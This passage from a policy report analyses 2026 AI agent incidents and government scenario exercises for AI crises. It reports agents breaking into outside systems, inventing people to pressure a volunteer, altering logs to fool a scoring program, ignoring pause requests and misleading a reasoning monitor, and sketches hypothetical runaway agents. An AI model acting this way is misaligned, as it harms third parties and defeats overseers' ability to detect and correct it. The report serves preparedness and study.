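Out-Law reports that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. That may help explain why they interacted with outside systems, but it does little to excuse their inventing people to put pressure on a volunteer. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI as seeing "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and says the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated. Still, the agents were trying to complete the challenge AISI had set them.

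The Hugging Face agents had less excuse, since their instructions limited them to one flaw in one program. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were carrying out the attack, so "we should continue". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

Some of these agents also did things that simply trying to pass the test does not explain. Some gave up their own tasks to gather credentials and access for what they called the collective. Others agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail, because the results might help the rest. But the collective was still trying to pass ExploitGym, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together on other tasks. The agents therefore probably adopted the group's goal rather than forming one of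 their own. This is also worrying, because an agent that accepts goals from strangers can end up serving almost any purpose.

Most of the evidence about these motives comes from the reasoning that models write before they act. Anthropic now says it should not have relied on such text alone to decide what Claude believed, and the same caution applies to the 97 agents interested in the scoring. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. A better test of motive would be to observe what an agent does when nothing more can help its task. The Hugging Face agents kept going after they had the right flags, but they thought the flags were not enough, so their persistence doesn't show whether they would have stopped once they believed nothing more could help.

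### A ladder of four scenarios

The scenarios below run from what has happened to what people fear most. Each row lists what it needs beyond the row above.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Human failure | Seen in these cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test incident | Finding and exploiting flaws for hours or days | A route out of the test | Poor isolation, slow detection | Yes |
| Deployment incident | Nothing new | Real accounts and permissions | Excessive permissions, no way for the agent to give up, safeguards missing or ignored | No, all were tests or training |
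| Runaway system | Staying hidden and paying for computing power | A copy of the model on computers its developer doesn't control | Stolen or freely available weights, and nobody checking who uses the computers | Parts of it |
| Organised resistance | Working together for months and recovering from shutdowns | Many copies in different companies and countries | Operators who depend on the systems or can't agree to switch them off | Cooperation, but not resistance |

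**Test incident.** The 2026 cases were only loosely "contained". OpenAI did not stop its tests until agents had entered other organisations' systems. Nobody stopped Anthropic's tests, because the company found the break-ins later, when it searched its records. AISI came closest to containment. It noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, began investigating within an hour and ended the tests.

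**Deployment incident.** Suppose that in March 2027 a hospital's managers tell their scheduling agent to clear a backlog of scans by Friday, but there are too few free appointments to do so. The agent comes across a contractor's password in an old email, uses it to enter the booking systems of two other hospital groups that share a scanning centre, and cancels their patients' appointments to make room. Those patients arrive on Monday to find their appointments cancelled, although no one attacked the hospital and the agent was carrying out the task it was given.

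This scenario needs no more capability than agents showed in July, but the safeguards would normally be on. In tests after the attack, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

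A small rate can still produce many incidents. If AISI's 8% rate fell 100-fold, to 0.08%, a service running 10,000 similar tasks a day would still have about eight incidents daily. This example is deliberately pessimistic, since booking a scan is nothing like a hacking challenge. But companies run far more agents in ordinary work than in tests, and many of the agents at work hold real passwords.

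No agent in these cases is known to have copied itself out of its developer's data centre, which is how most stories about a runaway system begin. Anthropic says Claude never tried to, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model after the attack.

An open-weight model can run outside its developer's control without having to escape, because anyone can download it. Suppose a gang runs such a model as an agent on stolen cloud accounts and tells it to extort money from hospital suppliers. Police then arrest the gang. The agent has no aims of its own, but it carries on because its task has no end point and nobody has told it to stop. It pays for new accounts with the money it collects. The hospitals call the developer, who can do nothing.

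An agent acting without authorization would need an income to keep running. At the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, about $11 an hour, one agent running continuously would cost around $8,000 a month. A successful extortionist could afford that, and a cheaper model would require less. But when Mythos 5 tried to register an email address, it could not get the money for a phone number, so earning a steady income is one of the abilities that agents have not yet been shown to have.

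Other parts of these scenarios have already happened. OpenAI's agents gained control of a research cluster and launched the attack on Hugging Face from a computer that another company's customer was renting. SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?* summarises a METR report from earlier in 2026. The report found that agents at leading companies could start small unauthorised deployments but that these would not survive a thorough investigation, which is reassuring only if someone carries one out.

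In **organised resistance**, many AI systems work together to prevent people from stopping them, as the AI might in the later stages of the British Take-Off scenario. RAND built its crisis game Robot Insurgency around this kind of threat.

The Hugging Face agents cooperated better than most people would have expected. They divided the work, appointed coordinators and used digital signatures to prove who had sent an order. The project could also outlast any single agent. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer copy with a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and adopted the signatures.

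They did not defend it against people, though. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, one agent assumed that a fault or an overloaded server had caused the loss of access and decided to wait. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time on 12 July, and the attack faded. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why the agents stopped. Agents often tried to get around automated security checks but very rarely wrote about hiding from humans.

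### Do the lower rungs lead to the upper ones?

Sceptics can point out that organised resistance requires a lasting aim that shutdown would defeat, and that none of these cases involved one. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no reason to influence what happens after the test ends. Better hacking skills would make it more dangerous during the test, but would not obviously give it such a reason.

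The attack was also less impressive than its size suggests. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Some ignored requests to pause and blocked one another's work, and others crashed their own systems. By 13 July, the agents had not found the general method of cheating they were looking for. Ordinary precautions would probably have stopped them. OpenAI has since added some precautions and paused part of its training.

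Newer models may behave better too. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so it is unknown what they would do in a real network.

Those who think the conditions are accumulating reply that an agent may not need an aim of its own to resist. More access, money and time help with almost any task, so an agent that will do anything to finish has a reason to seek them and to avoid being switched off. Researchers call these *instrumental goals*. The Hugging Face agents sought administrator rights and tried to alter the records of their own actions. They succeeded in making small changes to at least 96 of about 1,300 records, or 7%. The changes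 were meant to fool the scoring program, but the same skill would work against a human investigator.

OpenAI's training seems to have encouraged some of this behavior. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed the limits of their environment and communicated without permission more often as training went on, and OpenAI says that training reinforced the probing. A developer can make such behavior more common without noticing, and then give the model a longer task and better tools.

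People were also slow to notice. AISI took about three days. OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the agents rebuilt their message board and about two months after they first used one. Anthropic found its January case in August. A runaway system would have a better chance at the slowest of these organisations, and far worse ones will soon run agents that are just as capable.

Other AI systems may not raise the alarm, although in *AI 2027* a weaker model reports that Agent-4 is deceiving its developer. In the real attack, some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But in the records that Wijk and colleagues searched, only three to six agents considered telling a human, and none did. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reads other models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because Mythos 5's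 reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". One of the independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it might be the last one, because later agents could be better at hiding or people could get used to incidents that end without serious harm. The 2026 cases can't show whether that fear is justified, since they include only incidents that somebody found.

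The sceptics have the better argument about organised resistance, which would need either a lasting aim or an extreme form of task-seeking that nobody has observed. The argument that the conditions are accumulating is more convincing for a runaway system. Developers already do not control the weights of open-weight models, and these models are catching up in skill with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. An agent abandoned by a criminal could also become a runaway system without a deployment incident first, so planners should not wait for the earlier stages before preparing for this one.

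The hospital managers can do most about the deployment incident. They can give the scheduling agent an account that opens only their own booking system, remove old passwords from the emails it reads, and tell it to report any task it can't complete. Someone on duty should also be able to switch it off on a Saturday night without calling the contractor.

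## Rehearsing scenarios in exercises

The hospital managers' plan may name the person who can switch off the scheduling agent on a Saturday night, but they won't know whether the plan works until they test it. Suppose they ring the duty manager one Saturday and tell her, as a test, that the agent is cancelling other hospitals' appointments. She doesn't know which account controls the agent. The head of IT does, but the agent's calendar holds the only list of Sunday's urgent scans, which nobody considered when writing the plan. He wants the medical director's approval before he switches the agent off, and they take 50 minutes to reach the medical director.

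In an exercise like this, people take named roles and make decisions as they hear about a crisis in stages. They don't know who the attacker is, and they can misunderstand one another, refuse, or wait for someone else to decide. The writer of a storyline already knows the attacker and can have every official act promptly. Exercises are therefore good at showing where nobody has the power to act and where there would be delays that a writer would skip over.

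*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes three sizes of exercise. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players read about a situation and explain what they would do. A tabletop exercise takes longer to prepare and play. A full-scale war game lasts several days and can take more than a year to plan. The larger games give more detail, but organisers can repeat the smaller ones with many groups.

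### Two hours of Robot Insurgency

RAND runs a series of short tabletop exercises called "Day After AGI" on a platform named Infinite Potential. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs of one exercise, beginning in spring 2025. Each run took two hours, required no preparation, and had 11 to 14 players. The players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US President on security. A facilitator chaired the meeting as National Security Advisor. Players represented the interests of their assigned office but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it.

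The game opens with a briefing on a cyberattack that has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. Players question the expert who briefs them, then discuss their aims, the options their staff have prepared, and the likely consequences.

In all four runs, the players' response depended on who they thought had carried out the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI agent acting on its own, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same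 time. Players who feared a second attack leaned towards aggressive and disruptive measures, even though they still didn't know who was responsible.

Some steps made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But in every run, players doubted that the government could carry out a mass shutdown of machines. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, or what a shutdown would do to the economy. They also had no list of infrastructure to disconnect first, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. That list includes healthcare, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide whether to unplug its scanners.

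The second briefing is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have taken over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

All four groups now called for international cooperation, including with China, and thought a private channel set up before the crisis would have helped. A group that had spent the first turn preparing to confront China would have had to reverse its approach. Players in every run wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. In one run, players realised that the agents had probably compromised the phone and internet connections their plans relied on.

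Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players wanted citizens to help, perhaps by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that people might wreck equipment needed for the recovery and make the damage worse.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage. That was reasonable given the scenario, in which the agents had already spread around the world. But it is little evidence of how hard real agents would be to stop, because RAND wrote both turns in advance and deliberately emphasised loss of control. For the same reason, the game can't show whether any of the players' first-turn decisions would have worked.

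### What recurs in RAND's other games

By October 2025, RAND had run 52 games based on nine scenarios, according to Girven, one of the researchers involved. He counted more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people per two-hour game. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of games. Girven also announced a report on a scenario called Cyber Surprise. The table compares Robot Insurgency with other exercises that RAND has written up.

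| Exercise | Games | Players | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 | AI agents carry out a deadly cyberattack and spread |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 60–96 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, then an American company claims to have reached it |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 | A virus made with AI escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups seek similar weapons |
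| Societal Warfare | 7 | 70–112 | China exploits public anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure |
| European series | 17 | 170–272 | Several crises, played in Europe or set there |
| Germany, the Netherlands and France | 3 | 45–60 | Criminals use a state-backed AI model for cyberattacks, then an open-weight rival appears |

The player numbers for Two Moonshots, Societal Warfare and the European series are estimates based on the platform's usual 10 to 16 people per game. RAND ran the European series between October 2025 and February 2026.

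In several of these games, officials had to make decisions without being able to judge what an AI system could do. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players first had to decide whether to believe China's timetable and the American company's claim. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* that much depended on whether AI made existing biological threats somewhat worse or changed them completely. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France who had only the developer's account of its model's risks.

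In both Two Moonshots and the three European exercises, the company supplying the information had a stake in the decision. The American company wanted government support, and the European one had already received it. For the government, restricting the European company's model would also have meant admitting that it had backed the wrong project. The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face supports this finding, since the outside researchers could study only the period that OpenAI chose.

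Players also repeatedly lost time deciding what kind of event they faced. The European officials had not agreed when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so they debated that instead of responding. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports a similar delay, as players could not easily separate genuine protest from foreign influence or tell who was behind the break-ins and physical attacks. Another common request was for international cooperation, but the European officials found negotiations too slow to help once the crisis had begun.

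Other findings were each specific to one scenario. Players in Viral Uplift gave the highest priority to better monitoring for biological outbreaks, which would not help against a cyberattack. Players in Societal Warfare wanted to retrain workers and rebuild trust in AI companies. Those in Two Moonshots discussed relaxing energy regulations and giving AI companies access to classified data. A government that played only one of these games could easily assume that its findings apply to every scenario.

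A second turn can also test the first turn's solution. In the three European exercises, officials could at first put pressure on the developer of the state-backed model. That pressure no longer helped once another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The officials concluded that specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations was more useful than a broad public warning. The hospital managers would probably agree, since they can act on an instruction to install a particular fix.

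Players who hear the same briefing may still favor opposite policies. In Two Moonshots, those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. The game can't show which group was right, but it did show that they disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Players who thought it would were more willing to bypass the government's normal procedures.

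The repeated findings are weaker evidence than the number of games suggests. RAND used much the same format each time, and its notetakers looked for missing capabilities and plans, so every game was likely to produce a list of them. In Robot Insurgency, 33 of the 50 players were RAND staff or other analysts. These players may not know what serving officials can already do, so the capabilities they list as missing need to be checked.

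Some findings also go beyond what the players could have observed. The players in Societal Warfare concluded that hostile propaganda works because its audience already distrusts the government and AI companies. That may be true, but it is the opinion of former officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers. No members of the public were there to react to propaganda.

### Five futures in one day in Ottawa

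A Canadian exercise on 26 March 2025 covered a wider range of futures without staging a crisis. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the exercise, a one-day workshop held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies.

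They considered five futures for 2030, built from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. Three of the futures include artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Future in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stops improving | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Encourage adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
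| AI is advanced but short of AGI | People gradually hand over too many decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Several controllable superintelligences | War between their owners | Cooperate to avoid conflict |
| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves everyone |
| Superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

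International cooperation is the answer in all three superintelligence futures, but comparing them shows that it serves different purposes. A treaty that limits the military use of AI would help prevent a war between two countries that each control a superintelligence, but it would not necessarily stop a company from building one that nobody can control. Encouraging everyone to adopt AI makes sense if progress stops, but could make people too dependent on it if progress continues.

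Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments should prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years. They also recommend preventing anyone from developing either until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. Canada can't impose this on American or Chinese companies, so they suggest that Canada and similar countries lay the groundwork for agreements that the leading powers could join later.

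The workshop provides little support for these conclusions. The organisers chose futures that would highlight neglected dangers, and sent participants a background paper about them beforehand. The summary combined the discussion with other literature, so a reader can't tell how many participants would have reached the same conclusions without the paper. The format was still useful for comparing long-term strategies. To find out how long Canadian officials would take to agree on an emergency order, the organisers would need to give them roles, a crisis and a deadline.

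### Playing out a race in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, covers many years of competition between countries and AI companies. It usually has eight to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty or stealing a rival's research, and decides how to divide its AI research effort. It can keep either decision secret.

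All the teams choose their actions before they learn what the others have chosen. The facilitator works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice. The companies are trying to develop "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. If several teams deploy systems and one is unsafe, the outcome is bad for everyone.

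Three facilitators reported on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events, and it often wiped out a team's lead near the end. Companies told governments that safety was important but cut corners on it as the race tightened. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one side usually cheated.

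No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Some teams paused development earlier, and those games often ended better. This suggests that players find it easier to stop before they are close to having radically transformative AI.

If these 43 games were a random sample of all the games such groups might play, the true rate of delay would probably be below 7%. But more games would not show what a real company would do. Players know that the game is about to end and that nobody will die from a bad dice roll. They have also spent hours trying to win. A real executive has to live with the result and answer to courts and colleagues. OpenAI, for example, paused part of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, though much less was at stake than in the game's final turn.

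The result is more worrying because of who played. At least 39 of the games included people working or training in AI development or governance, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. If even these players did not delay, believing that AI is dangerous may not be enough to make someone stop in the middle of a race.

Some other patterns come partly from the rules. Governments in the game usually reacted too late, but the designers had set companies to race ahead unless governments took the initiative, and no team could take more than two policy actions in two years. The designers also made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, though they now think the game's pace was more realistic than their estimates.

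Players also portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and the facilitators became more willing to accept China winning the race, as long as Western countries kept their autonomy. Most players came from the United States or Europe, so their portrayal is evidence of how they imagine the Chinese government, not of how it would behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they had filled-in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

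### Finding gaps and predicting choices

It is hard to predict officials' behaviour from any of these games because so few groups played them. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate with China in the second turn. If only half of all similar groups would want this, all four groups in a sample would still want it one time in 16. Viral Uplift had 119 participants, but they played in ten groups and heard one another's arguments, so their opinions were not independent.

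RAND defends its games as having a different purpose, which Girven describes as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues expect the US government to make much of its AGI policy in response to crises, because nobody can foresee AGI's effects well enough to legislate for all of them in advance. They want officials to find out what they lack before a crisis begins.

A single group can be enough to find a gap. If the duty manager can't find the account that controls the scheduling agent, the hospital has a problem, even if she isn't typical of duty managers. Further games help because different people notice different gaps. Suppose each group has a one-in-four chance of noticing a particular gap, such as the compromised phone lines that came up in one run of Robot Insurgency. The chance that at least one group notices it is 68% with four independent groups (1 − 0.75⁴) and 94% with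 ten. The real chances are lower if the organisers keep inviting people with similar backgrounds.

An exercise is also more useful when its participants can close the gaps they find. Defense One (2026) reports on a war game for members of the US Congress in which attackers used stolen credentials, interfered with logistics systems and finally hijacked an AI system through prompt injection. Lawmakers may know less about cyberattacks than analysts, but they can change the law if they find that an agency lacks a power it needs.

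The defence works for gaps that somebody can check after the game. An official can find out within a day whether a private channel to Beijing exists. The game did not test whether China would answer or its help would matter, so a player's request for a channel is only a reason to look into one.

Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with some of the missing capabilities added, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether faster identification changes what players decide, but not whether the government can build such a capability. People have to test that in practice, as the hospital managers would if they restored one ward's records from the offline copy and timed it.

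An exercise can also miss a gap if its designers choose the wrong crisis. If the contractor helps write the hospital's exercise, the scenario will probably assume that the contractor's login keeps working. The managers should ask somebody with no stake in the result to write the exercise, and should not tell the players which system will fail.

*Red Kraken*, a study by the American think tank CSIS that discusses attacks on transport infrastructure, urges Congress to support war games in which AI agents try out alternative Chinese, Russian and Iranian campaigns. Agents could play far more games than officials have time for, and might find an attack that the designers had overlooked. But people could not infer how likely a real government is to choose an attack from how often the agents chose it, and they would still have to check whether the attack could work outside the game.

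## Turning scenarios into thresholds, response capabilities and legal duties

Exercises can reveal more missing powers and equipment than a government can afford. To choose among them, officials usually rank dangers by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. They could instead look for robust options, which work acceptably in many futures, including unlikely ones. The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions even with the same figures.

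### Expected loss and regret

Suppose a government can do nothing, improve its cyber defences, or build a general crisis response with the staff and legal powers to act in any AI emergency. The table gives the total loss from each choice in three of the British scenarios, including the cost of preparing. (The units and numbers are invented.)

| Choice | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
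| No preparation | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Cyber defence only | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| General crisis response | 20 | 30 | 50 |

If officials think Slow Burn has an 80% chance and the other two scenarios have 10% each, the expected loss from doing nothing is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 100, or 16. The expected loss is 19 for cyber defence and 24 for general response, so with these probabilities the government should do nothing.

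*Regret* is the loss a choice produces minus the smallest loss any choice would have produced in the same scenario. In Take-Off, the smallest possible loss is 50, so a government that did nothing and lost 100 has a regret of 50.

| Choice | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Cyber defence only | 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| General crisis response | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

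A government that wants to minimize its largest regret should build the general response, even though that option had the highest expected loss.

The expected-loss rule needs very accurate probabilities to identify the best option here. If Open Frontier and Take-Off are equally likely, doing nothing is best when each has less than about a 14% chance, cyber defence is best from there up to 20%, and general response is best above 20%. Hardly anyone could show that the chance of Take-Off is 10% rather than 20%. Because expected loss is an average, it is also a poor guide for a country that might not recover from the worst outcome.

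The regret rule needs no probabilities, but it depends heavily on which scenarios are on the list. If officials remove Take-Off as too far-fetched, cyber defence has the lowest maximum regret, at 10. If they add a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance, the rule gives it the same weight as any other scenario. Both rules also need loss figures, which are guesswork for a scenario like Take-Off.

Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making* to improve the choices themselves. It applies the test-and-revise sequence described at the start to hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. In the example, general response does badly in Slow Burn because the government pays 20 for something it hardly uses. Suppose officials drop the standing staff and keep only the cheap parts, such as a named lead agency, a tested list of contacts and emergency powers already in law. If the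 losses are then 5, 35 and 65, the expected loss is 14 and the largest regret is 15. This beats all three original choices by both rules, so ministers no longer have to agree on the probability of Take-Off. An option this good may not exist in practice, but officials have to look beyond the original choices to find out.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a related argument for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from AI accidents and attacks. He describes four futures in which AI brings large benefits but causes damage ranging from minor to far greater than the benefits. In the middle two, a country that gets advanced AI late but suffers 5% less damage can end up ahead of the country that got it first.

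The size of this effect depends on how much damage AI does. Suppose AI brings the leading country 100 a year in benefits and 95 in damage. The leader gains 5 a year, while a follower with 5% less damage gains 9.75. If the follower starts three years late, it catches up about six years after the leader started. If the damage is only 20 a year, the leader gains 80 a year and the follower 81, so catching up takes 243 years. Resilience is therefore more like insurance than a strategy that wins in every future, and Jackson accepts that it matters less when accidents are rare and small.

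### What Britain's risk register leaves out

Britain ranks dangers in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, which describes the 2023 edition, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, the worst version they find plausible, and then estimate its likelihood and impact.

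Planning around one version of a risk can go wrong even when officials identify the right risk. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the register from 2008 to 2020. The plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. According to the Cabinet Office's July 2026 progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, planners have since widened their approach to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread.

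The register has a different problem with AI because it covers only acute risks, meaning distinct events that need an emergency response. A separate analysis covers chronic risks, which do gradual harm. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include loss of control over AI, and the minister replied that the register treats AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

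The new edition came out on 14 July, a week before OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That attack was too small to be a national emergency, but it took place over a few days and somebody had to stop it. A larger attack of the same kind would meet the register's definition of acute.

The register deals better with AI as a means of attack. Defence Online (2026) reports that the 2026 edition added seven risks, including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water supplies and police systems. The edition also added "digital resilience failure", which draws on the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update disabled computers around the world. After a water company loses its network, emergency services have to do much the same things whether or not criminals used AI.

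Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the assessment for ignoring emerging risks more than two years away, but that limit applies only to malicious risks. The assessment looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, and harm caused by an agent that nobody told to do harm might count as an accident. Professional Security argues for at least ten years for all risks, which would help with slow-moving dangers, but for AI even two years is a long time. If the time horizon for cyber tasks keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it will grow about 34-fold in two years, and a likelihood based on past attacks will soon be out of date.

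Besides planning for the risks on its list, the British government develops general capabilities for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of critical services. In 2026 it assessed all 23 of its response capabilities and, for the first time, had a dedicated team challenge the results. It is also considering whether to use several scenarios for each risk, with changes to the method due from 2027. But the capability assessment uses reasonable worst cases, so it won't show whether the 23 capabilities would be enough to deal with AI agents out of control unless someone has written a worst case for that.

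### The capability-based planning pilot

Mengesha and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a pilot study in August 2026. They chose four kinds of threat, described each using three questions with two possible answers each, and planned one scenario for each of the eight combinations of answers.

| Threat | Questions |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI in a few hands or many? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
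| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? Does the actor have the authority to use AI this way? Does AI act without human approval? |
| Biological attack or accident | Does anyone intend it? Does the actor have the authority? Is the AI in a few hands or many? |
| Cyberattack or accident | Does anyone intend it? Is the AI in a few hands or many? Does AI act without human approval? |

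The aim was variety, whatever the likelihood of each scenario. Mengesha and colleagues had seen that a lack of variety skewed the list of capabilities American emergency planners once drew up, because 12 of their 15 scenarios concerned terrorism. Four threats with eight scenarios each make 32 scenarios, although the study later refers to 28 and 29.

The researchers then listed 65 things a government might need to do. Each combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". A rater assesses one of these against a scenario by answering three yes-or-no questions and giving two scores from 1 to 3.

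Take the abandoned extortion agent described earlier, and suppose it runs on rented computers in a London data centre. The capability is an order that makes the data centre suspend the agent's account. A rater might answer as follows:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this? Yes.
- **Deployable:** could a competent government do it in time without special preparation? No, if Parliament has to pass a law first.
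- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it? Yes, if nothing else can stop the agent.
- **Effectiveness:** 3 if this is the only copy, or 2 if others are running abroad.
- **Externalities**, meaning the harm done by the measure itself: 1 if the order affects one account, but 3 if it cuts off a hospital that uses the same computers and patients suffer lasting harm.

The ratings stay separate instead of being added up, so a government can apply different decision rules to them. Each rule is based on the share of scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions.

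| Rule | A scenario counts if the capability… |
|---|---|
| No-regret | is applicable, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | scores 3 for effectiveness and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | scores at least 2 for effectiveness and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | is necessary and scores at least 2 for effectiveness |
| Worst-case | meets the load-bearing conditions in a scenario that threatens human existence |

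("No-regret" here means useful and not too harmful. It has nothing to do with the regret calculation above.)

Mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule. The decisive-only rule changed the order. Coordination helps in most crises but rarely ends one, and mobilising institutions fell to 4% of scenarios. Containing an AI system already in use is needed less often but can stop a crisis outright, and it rose to 32%, the highest share under that rule. If the team rated 28 scenarios, those figures correspond to one scenario and nine.

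Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rankings really are this stable, a government could act before it settles how much risk to accept. But the rules are bound to agree somewhat, because four of the five accept an effectiveness score of 2, and every scenario that counts under the worst-case rule also counts under the load-bearing rule. The one rule that requires a higher score gave a different answer. A minister should therefore decide whether the country most needs help in many crises or the power to stop a few, because the ratings don't answer that question.

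The rankings deserve little weight. Only 13 of the 65 capabilities were rated, and the other 52 could easily include one that would rank above all 13. The researchers did the rating themselves and gave each of the 13 at most two ratings. They describe the numbers as illustrative and hold the ranking "lightly". A complete set of ratings would take thousands of judgements from outside experts.

The pilot also found that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). This complicates the advice to start with coordination, because a government that improved only coordination would still fail in those scenarios, though it would do better in many of the others.

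Preparation seems to matter more for some threats than for others. In the pilot, a government could not improvise 62% of what the scenarios called for in loss of control and 57% in concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. This order is plausible, since governments already have public health agencies and cyber response teams that can provide part of the response, but have never had to shut down an AI system that resists.

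The scenarios lean towards severe outcomes because the researchers chose the most severe one whenever several fitted the same combination. They report that every scenario could happen in at least two of the government's five futures, and conclude that the resulting plans fit within its declared uncertainty. Yet only 14% of the scenarios fit Slow Burn, one of those futures. If it arrives, the government will have prepared mostly for things that cannot happen, just as general response wastes 20 in the regret table. The pilot has no column for cost, so it can't show whether the risk of wasted preparation is worth taking.

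### Response plans and the power to act

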